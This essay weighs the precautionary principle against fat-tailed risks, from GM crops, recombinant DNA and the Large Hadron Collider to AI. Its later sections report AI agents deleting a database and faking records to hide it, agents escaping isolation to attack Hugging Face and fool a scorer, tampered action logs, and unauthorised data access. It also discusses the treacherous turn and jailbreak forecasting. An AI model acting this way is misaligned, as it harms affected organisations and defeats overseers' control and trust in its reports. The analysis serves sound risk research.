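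The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, but he argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the strong version forbids that too. He thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of a new technology more than the risks of going without it, partly from a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

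The maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has a similar problem. It is meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Following the rule would mean banning it. He finds the rule more attractive when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it means giving up little. With AI, he says, eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

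Benefits can be fat-tailed as well. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls unlikely but enormous gains "miracles" and suggests that they may mirror the worst cases. *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (Rowell, 2021) includes curing cancer and eradicating mosquito-borne diseases among its examples. If a technology's possible gains and losses both had infinite means, its expected value would be undefined, so no one could decide from fat tails alone whether to go ahead. Baum (2014) calls the choice a "great downside dilemma", since people must either risk catastrophe or live without the technology.

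The two tails aren't quite symmetrical, though, because people can usually develop a postponed cure later but can't undo their own extinction. Delay does kill patients whom the cure would have saved, and their loss is permanent too, but everyone else still has a future. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* (2005) favors weighing gains and losses on the same scale over following a rule of "better safe than sorry", yet still concludes that new and transformative technologies deserve a high degree of caution.

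### Harm that can spread

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution only for actions that might cause "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed. They would require anyone proposing such an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

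Their reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per gamble, the chance of ruin reaches one half after about 6,900 gambles. This assumes the risk is the same for every gamble. If each gamble were half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2 in 10,000.

This filter answers the objection about railways, because a train crash doesn't cause trains to crash everywhere else. When people object that nothing is totally safe, even crossing a road, Taleb and colleagues similarly reply that one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill the others. They also exempt vaccines, and they wouldn't take precautions on behalf of humanity against a Loch Ness monster, since it could hurt only people at Loch Ness.

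Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only where a danger is both systemic and fat-tailed, but a new technology has no losses from which to estimate a tail, so applying this filter still requires judgement. They infer the fat tail from how closely the parts of the system are connected, and say that analysts can recognise a systemic risk without knowing what the specific harm would be. This inference is doubtful, because a technology can spread around the world without spreading any serious harm. And because they treat ruin as infinitely bad, their argument against any technology that fails the test has the same difficulty as Pascal's mugging, in that even a tiny probability of ruin outweighs any ordinary benefit.

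### Modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues think the fat-tail argument clearly condemns genetically modified crops. The crops can breed with wild plants, so nobody could recall all the modified genes, and almost everyone eats corn in processed foods. In 2014, nearly 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. They argue that in selective breeding, harmful changes die out locally over many generations, while genetic engineers put a new combination of genes into fields everywhere at once. On the web page for their project, *The Precautionary Principle*, they limit the claim to transgenic crops, which carry transferred genes.

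The writer David Ropeik objects that none of the studies Taleb and colleagues cite points to ruin as they define it (excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*). Another critic replies that the environment selects among modified plants just as it does among conventional ones (excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Logic for using precautionary principle with GMOs faulty*). Conventional breeding can also cause widespread failure. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop because breeders had given most hybrids the same vulnerable trait. Seed companies replaced those hybrids within about two years. Taleb and colleagues agree that growing one crop everywhere is dangerous in itself, but say that genetic engineering makes the danger much worse.

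Taleb and his co-authors dismiss demands for biological expertise as the "carpenter fallacy", since nobody expects an expert on the odds at roulette to be a carpenter. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked this reply (Gelman 2015). But a carpenter might know whether the wheel is level, which affects the odds.

The evidence since then favours the critics. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental damage, although weeds that had evolved herbicide resistance were a major problem for farmers. The biology of the crops is more reassuring than this record. Corn barely survives without farmers, and a gene for tolerating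 weedkiller gives little advantage to a wild plant that nobody sprays. These reasons apply to particular crops, and wouldn't apply to an organism designed to spread through the wild.

A ban would also have drawbacks. The journalist Ronald Bailey, in an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project as *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016), calls it a great moral wrong to give up known benefits because of unjustified talk of ruin. One disputed case is golden rice, which was engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A. Taleb and colleagues point to alternatives such as adding vitamins to food, and compare using modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison assumes that modified crops carry a risk of ruin, which is what the two sides disagree about.

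They treat nuclear power more leniently because its risks are well studied and an accident's effects are far from global. The first reason is shaky, because the lowest calculated accident rates fit the record poorly. The second is better, since radioactive material disperses and decays but doesn't reproduce. They would still apply the principle to nuclear power in large quantities, but they don't say how large. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that modified crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples of where to apply worst-case reasoning, and he took this as a warning about applying it to other cases.

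### Recombinant DNA

When biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, they faced a danger that could reproduce. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written partly with AI in mind, reports that Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to bacterial DNA in 1972. The natural next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, Berg and others published a letter calling for a pause in some experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

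Judged by the filter that Taleb and colleagues later proposed, this research would have looked very bad in 1974, because bacteria multiply, pass between people and can't be recalled. But a permanent ban would have prevented a great deal of medicine, including the human insulin that companies have made in modified bacteria since the early 1980s.

The scientists instead matched the containment to the experiment. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories or bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Researchers then tested whether the steps leading to a disaster could happen. In 1979, a team at the US National Institutes of Health reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus didn't infect the mice that received them. The institutes relaxed their guidelines as such results came in.

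This was much better evidence than a few years without an epidemic, because each experiment gave the feared mechanism a chance to work. But it applied only to the kinds of experiment that people tested, and biologists can now use methods developed from the original technique to alter dangerous viruses.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Some people feared that the collider would create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists couldn't test for these supposed dangers in stages, because the only test was to run the collider at full energy. The feared harm was global and irreversible, so it would have met two of the conditions for precaution.

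But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years. If a proton of energy E hits a stationary proton of mass m, the energy available in the collision is about

√(2E × mc²)

The collider's design energy was 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray produces a collision of that energy when its own energy, E, is about 10^17 electronvolts, and many carry more. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, estimated in its 2008 safety review that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme on Earth about 100,000 times. Unlike the light lorries that crossed the bridge before a heavy one, these collisions were already at or above the collider's energy.

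The record had one gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, while the collider could make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The last step in the collider's safety case fills this gap by pointing to the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough that they would have stopped even the fast black holes. This evidence also avoids the worry about lucky observers, because nobody's existence depends on the survival of a distant white dwarf.

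### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people often demand too much evidence before they will discuss a catastrophe at all. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the larger a possible disaster, the less probable it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

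Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He argues that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss warnings from leading researchers such as Stuart Russell. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Even at that rate, risking eight billion lives once means 800 expected deaths.

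Price is right about attention, which takes little effort to give. His principle is less helpful in deciding on measures with serious drawbacks, such as a ban, and by itself it would have us take seriously any story about a large enough disaster. He relies on experts to screen the stories. In the case of AI, he acknowledges that major figures disagree, and he puts the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger. That is a reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't show whose estimate is correct.

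Other writers want a credible mechanism before they would apply precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply his version of the precautionary principle only to realistic threats. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because Gardiner's rule is for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, and dismissing a threat as unrealistic means assigning it a low one.

Waiting for a known mechanism of harm can also be a mistake. Companies sold chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants from the 1930s, but chemists didn't work out how these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. A rule that required a stated mechanism would have given no protection for the first forty years. The lack of a known mechanism should therefore lower an estimate of danger, but not to zero, and it is a reason to choose inexpensive monitoring over a ban.

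### Five questions, and AI

These cases suggest asking five questions about a feared technology. Has anyone described a mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe? Could the harm itself reach the whole world? Could people reverse the harm? Would it unfold too fast for them to correct? Has something similar already happened in nature?

| | Mechanism | Reach of the harm | Reversible? | Speed | Natural precedent |
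|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | none shown for global ruin | local so far | seed yes, escaped genes often no | seasons or years | partial (breeding, natural gene transfer) |
| Nuclear reactors | well understood | regional | slowly | hours or days | little help |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | plausible, testable in steps | possibly global | not once established | days or weeks | partial (bacteria exchange genes) |
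| The collider | speculative physics | global | no | unknown | very strong (cosmic rays) |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one reassuring answer can be enough to rule out a catastrophe. The collider looks alarming in three columns, but the answer in the last column is enough to clear it. Reactors have a proven way of failing, but the harm they can cause is limited in extent.

People disagree about nearly every column for AI. Those who favour strong precaution describe a mechanism in which a very capable system pursues aims that conflict with people's and resists attempts to stop it. Critics reply that several steps are speculative, especially the one from loss of control to extinction. On reach, the first group notes that software can be copied around the world in minutes and that many organisations depend on the same few models.

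The sharpest disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who rejected extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its large effects to take decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, which would leave time to notice and fix mistakes. Their opponents answer that an AI system that improves its successors, or acts directly over the internet, wouldn't have to wait for slow organisations. Reversibility also depends partly on how a company releases its system, since it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

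AI has no close natural precedent, as particle colliders do in cosmic rays. The nearest is human intelligence, which harmed many other species. Critics object that evolution shaped humans to compete for survival and that engineers don't have to build AI that way.

Of the four cases, recombinant DNA is the closest to AI, because in both, researchers can test some steps of the feared mechanism before the whole sequence is possible. The tests may be less reassuring for AI, because an AI system, unlike bacteria in a sealed laboratory, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently outside the test.

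## Is the harm record of generative AI since 2022 reassuring?

AI systems have also been tried on a very large scale outside the laboratory. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, came into mass use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. According to OpenAI, by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Companies have built similar models into agents, which plan and act with little supervision, for example by placing orders or changing software. Nobody has publicly traced a disaster with thousands of deaths to any of these systems.

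### Harms so far

The documented harms are mostly small by the standards of wars and epidemics. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, describes an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. It also describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the loss. Families have sued AI companies over deaths they blame on chatbots. For larger dangers, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, the study has no losses to count, so it cites expert warnings, including the International AI Safety Report 2026.

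Public lists of AI incidents leave many out. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports and volunteers, so its count can rise just because AI gets more attention. Journalists may also stop covering some kinds of failure once they become common. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is by far the larger error, partly because businesses want to protect their reputations.

Other records overcount harm. AI companies report how many accounts they ban and how much content they remove, but these totals include attempts at harm that the companies prevented, and they rise when detection improves. In 2024, OpenAI removed shared links in bulk after it dropped a feature, and these removals would have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Lawsuits are only allegations and are also hard to count. Trout and colleagues found 173 suits over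 generative AI from 2023 to 2025 in one database, but cite another count of about 800 AI suits by American consumers in 2025 alone.

Counts of misbehaving agents differ even more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than it had made public (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures can't all measure the same thing, and none is a rate of harm.

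### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven for AI, to find out whether it is becoming more reliable. They averaged four measures of incidents: public reports, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. They did the same for five measures of use, such as active users, messages and business spending. With 2023 set at 1, the incident index reached 3.8 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one measure still gave a fall of between 69% and 89%.

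This evidence is encouraging but rough. The indices cover only three years, several measures have no figures for 2023, and the incident index mixes real harms with attempts that companies blocked. Some of the growth in use may also create little opportunity for harm, since newer models can process far more text to answer the same question. The only comparison within a single company is less impressive. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the number per message fell by only about 12%. The improvement may be larger if detection also got better, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

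Trout and colleagues also think that the largest losses are growing, but they give examples, not measurements. In 2022 the notable case was the airline's refund. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that it said had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

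We should expect some of the growth in record losses simply because there are more incidents. If losses follow a power law with α = 1, 3.8 times as many incidents will typically make the largest loss 3.8 times as large, even if the distribution hasn't changed. The increase from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is far greater, but we can't tell from a few memorable cases how much of it is a trend.

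The two findings are compatible. Average harm per use is the number of incidents per use multiplied by the average loss per incident, so a fivefold rise in the average loss would cancel an 80% fall in frequency. If the losses are fat-tailed, a single disaster could cause such a rise.

### Why the record might be reassuring

One can argue for reassurance without relying on these indices. Hundreds of millions of people have used generative AI for a wide range of purposes, and some have tried hard to make it do harm. If it gave ordinary users the means to kill thousands, or failed catastrophically in everyday work, the evidence should be obvious by now. Developers have also learned from failures that appeared only in use. Scores on published tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness have kept improving from one generation of models to the next.

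The volume of use is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of it is recent. If use grew about 4.4-fold a year, as the usage index suggests, then 2025 accounts for 78% of all use from 2023 to 2025. By the rule of three, the absence of a disaster in that period rules out only rates above three disasters per that amount of use, or about 2.3 a year at the 2025 level. (Counting years instead of uses gives a limit of about one a year.)

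Uses of generative AI are also not independent trials. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of businesses at once, just as one flood can damage many houses on the same floodplain.

### Crying wolf

The reassuring case also draws on failed predictions. In December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending. Critics often mention GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release. They also point to proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a threshold that later models passed without disaster.

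Some of these weren't predictions of catastrophe. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because of worries about misinformation and other everyday misuse, and someone can want rules for a model without expecting it to kill anyone. It is too early to judge other forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2023 that systems smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so we can't say he was wrong about that until 2043.

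The blogger Scott Alexander replies that the danger could still be real even if many warnings did come too early. Suppose a doctor keeps raising the dose of a new drug, and a colleague warns each time that the dose may be too high. The patient's survival so far doesn't show that every dose is safe. Similarly, years of false rumours that Fidel Castro was dying didn't show that he would never die. When nobody knows at what point a danger begins, a cautious person will warn about it before that point, and will look wrong until it is reached.

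Some of Alexander's readers objected, correctly, that failed warnings should still count against a forecaster, but how much they count depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 90% chance that AI becomes catastrophic at one of the next ten tenfold increases in training computation, with each equally likely, and a 10% chance that it never does. After four safe increases, her belief in an eventual catastrophe should fall from 90% to 84%. But her estimate for the very next increase should rise from 9% to 14%, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer increases. If she had been 90% sure that the catastrophe would come within the first four increases, the same record would be strong evidence against her view.

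Alexander's argument therefore protects forecasts that leave the timing open, but gives no reason to believe them. We know that drugs have a lethal dose and bridges have a breaking load, but people still disagree about whether AI has a catastrophic threshold. Forecasters can make their warnings easier to test by saying in advance which systems they expect to be dangerous and what they would count as evidence that they were wrong.

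### Stronger systems

People who compare the record to the turkey's argue that it comes from systems less capable than those now arriving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, that length was about 4 minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, it was at least 16 hours, more than 200 times as long. Trout and colleagues put the recent doubling time at roughly four months, which means about an eightfold increase each year.

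A longer task isn't necessarily more dangerous, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Still, billions of conversations with models that could do only a few minutes' work are weak evidence about models that can do a day's work or more. The strongest models have also often had the least exposure, and most of the public record comes from weaker systems. Anthropic, for example, at first restricted access to Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

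Nick Bostrom gave another reason for doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system might have aims that conflict with people's and understand that they would change it or shut it down if they found out. It would then do best to cooperate while it is weak and act on its aims only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The system's earlier good behaviour would be part of the process that led to the disaster, as the feeding was for the turkey.

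The treacherous turn requires a system to have lasting aims, understand its situation and keep up a pretence during testing. We can't tell from good behaviour whether a system meets these conditions, and it isn't a sign of deception, because a safe system would behave well too.

### What each hypothesis predicted

The dispute becomes easier to settle if we apply the likelihood ratio and ask what each view predicted for 2022–2026.

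| Hypothesis | Prediction for 2022–2026 | Evidence from the absence of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots enable many ordinary users to carry out mass-casualty attacks | one or more attacks | strong evidence against |
| AI makes a rare kind of attack somewhat more likely | probably no attack | weak evidence against |
| Models like GPT-4 will soon take control from people | a catastrophe | close to a refutation |
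| Far more capable systems will escape control | no catastrophe yet | almost none |
| Far more capable systems will stay under control | no catastrophe yet | almost none |

The absence of mass-casualty attacks caused by AI since 2022 is evidence about the risk from ordinary misuse. If AI caused one such attack a year on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 2%. That is a good reason to reject the most alarming claims about the chatbots of 2023. But if the average were one attack in 20 years, the chance of seeing none would be 82%, so the record is also consistent with a rate that most governments would consider unacceptable.

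The lack of catastrophes so far also reflects developers' safeguards and the small number of people who want to commit mass murder. Developers ban some users, withhold some capabilities and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Because the record comes from models with these safeguards, it would be a poor guide to the harm from an equally capable model that anyone could download and alter.

In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This risk is different because people who expected it from far more capable systems had no reason to expect a catastrophe from the chatbots of 2023. The absence of one therefore changes the odds very little in either direction. People who expect loss of control and people who doubt it differ more in their predictions about smaller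 failures along the way, and there were many of those in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented failure began with a test of hacking skill at OpenAI in July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The attackers seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it.

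The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. Its findings are limited because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked data on some of the activity, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

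Anthropic also disclosed four incidents between July and September in which people had mistakenly connected its models to the internet during security tests, according to Hindustan Times. One model entered the systems of a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. California's complaint against OpenAI also alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

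On one reading, these are faults that people caught in time. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion article by a manager at a security company, points out that the July attack came from an evaluation, not a criminal campaign. The companies could therefore find and fix weaknesses before criminals used similar methods widely. The agents were also only trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were seeking lasting power.

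"Caught and contained" overstates how well the July incident was handled. The test was no longer controlled once the agents broke into another company's computers, at Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees the attack as a warning of worse to come. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. In July, agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. She felt this was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover, and thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running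 inside an AI company.

The six-month forecast is useful because evidence could count against it, if investigators have enough access to check. The "halfway" claim is much harder to assess because it isn't a probability, and the remaining steps may be far more difficult than the earlier ones. Cotra herself describes a long sequence in which hidden agents recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control of AI development while governments come to depend on them.

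The incidents are best treated as precursors, like the shuttle's burned seals. Agents broke rules in pursuit of a goal, cooperated without permission and interfered with oversight, and the feared catastrophe would involve part of the same mechanism. If California's figure is right and OpenAI lost control of agents 80 times without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 4% on the chance that the next such incident leads to one. The bound applies only if the next incident resembles the earlier ones, and more capable agents could make that incident worse. A run of incidents that end harmlessly could also lead to normalization of deviance, as it did at NASA.

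These incidents are evidence that AI systems get harder to control as they become more capable. As a hypothetical example, someone might think such failures had a 60% chance of happening by 2026 if that view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The failures should then triple that person's odds that the view is right. They are much weaker evidence about whether a loss of control would end in extinction.

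This misbehaviour fits a general problem of control better than it fits the treacherous turn. A patient deceiver would have avoided an attack that investigators could reconstruct from 70,000 messages. But people can study only the misbehaviour they find, and Cotra notes that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than human investigators. Later agents that aimed to deceive people might leave less evidence.

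It is also uncertain whether the faults have been repaired. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. The company wasn't sure of the cause, but suspected that the behaviour might be a side effect of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

METR's July investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably remove its causes. Closing the route that agents took to Hugging Face prevents a repeat of that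 attack but doesn't explain why hundreds of them were willing to join it.

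## Can the tail of AI losses be estimated before a catastrophe?

A statistician testing whether AI losses are fat-tailed would want a long list of losses in the same unit, with no large ones missing. They could then fit a power law and check it in the usual ways. Even then, telling an α of 1.2 from an α of 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 150 losses above the threshold.

Nobody has a list of losses from AI. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, which makes the losses hard to identify. Researchers therefore use substitutes, including models' behaviour in tests, losses from cyberattacks and expert judgement.

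### Extrapolating rare responses

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before release, and the public then sends it billions. If a million requests each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful response, there is a 63% chance of at least one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from a small test. Anthropic uses jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) to explain the problem, since one will probably succeed if people make enough attempts.

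Their method starts from the chance that a request gets a harmful response, which they call its elicitation probability. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 would probably look safe in a single trial, but the elicitation probability is still 1 in 10,000. The forecast then goes like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
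3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above each one. Extreme value theory predicts a line here if the scores belong to the Gumbel family.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in n should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

In an invented example, 1 test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10^(−4). The exponent's size falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the method's assumption it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

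Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

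The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method also assumes that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but attackers change their approach when it fails. The study also covers a limited range of request volumes. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT almost 30,000 times as many messages a day as the largest number of requests in the study, although only a small share would have been attempts to get dangerous information.

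Even perfect forecasts of elicitation probabilities wouldn't show whether AI losses are fat-tailed. An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, and it measures how likely a response is, not how much harm would follow. Somebody would still have to act on the instructions in the response, and the number of victims could be zero or thousands.

### Training models to fail predictably

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on toxic messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and underestimated it for all eleven models they tested.

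They show that this tends to happen when users send a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. Drawing the line differently can't fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", measure the error in using the test to predict the worst results in deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one game, where a model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the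 highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore blocked adjustments that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a risk score.

With that safeguard, the squared error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. Ordinary safety training lowered the chance of a leak about as much but cut the squared error less than sixfold. Making a model safer therefore doesn't necessarily make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a second game, where an agent had to cross a grid without hitting traps, ordinary training improved the forecast as much as the new method did.

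For the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only the kinds of rare input used in training. The method can make a known kind of rare failure more predictable, but developers have to find some examples of it first.

### Borrowing the record of cyberattacks

Insurers have far more data on cyberattacks and software failures than on AI. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to estimate how often to expect a cyber catastrophe. Insurers call catastrophes "cats", so a "kitten" is a smaller event, costing less than $1 billion.

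An AI model sorted the claims and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Four of the largest were catastrophes, including the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The researchers checked 300 claims that the model had linked to such events and found four mistakes. Deductibles and policy limits hide the full cost in dollars, so they measured an event's size by its number of victims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. This is a rough substitute for cost, since the costliest of the four catastrophes, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, ranked only third.

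A power law fitted these sizes well, with an α of about 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The table shows the expected wait for larger events, based on their assumption that a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Assumed loss | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
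| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 times | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years |

(They also give 906 years for an event 1,000 times as large, but that breaks the pattern of the other figures and would better suit an event about 500 times as large.)

The first row matches the record, which has one event of MOVEit's size in five years. This is a weak test because the curve comes from the same record. An independent list of cyber catastrophes is a stronger test. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list has nine events since 1998 that were at least ten times as large, whereas the curve predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses on the list came before 2005 and that only three of the nine events have happened since then. That is a fair defence of the estimate for today, but it also suggests that the rate of large events can change a lot within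 30 years.

The waits are averages over 10,000 fits to resampled data. Averaging waits makes catastrophes look rarer than averaging probabilities would. Suppose two equally plausible fits gave waits of 50 and 362 years. The average wait would be 206 years, but the average annual probability would be 1 in 88.

It is also unclear whether the tail continues that far. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not by a statistically significant margin. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

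They conclude that insurers could cope with a $200 billion loss, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than that. But setting a premium requires an expected loss as well as a frequency, and at an α of 0.74, the expected loss is infinite unless there is a maximum loss. By their figures, events between MOVEit's size and 100 times that size would cost about $3 billion a year on average, or about $7 billion if the range extends to 1,000 times MOVEit's size.

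This record is relevant to AI losses that would arise in a similar way, as when a supplier's faulty update disrupts thousands of businesses. AI could still change the tail, by helping attackers find security flaws or helping defenders fix them first. A record of claims that ends in 2024 can't show which effect will be larger.

### Scenarios and borrowed tails

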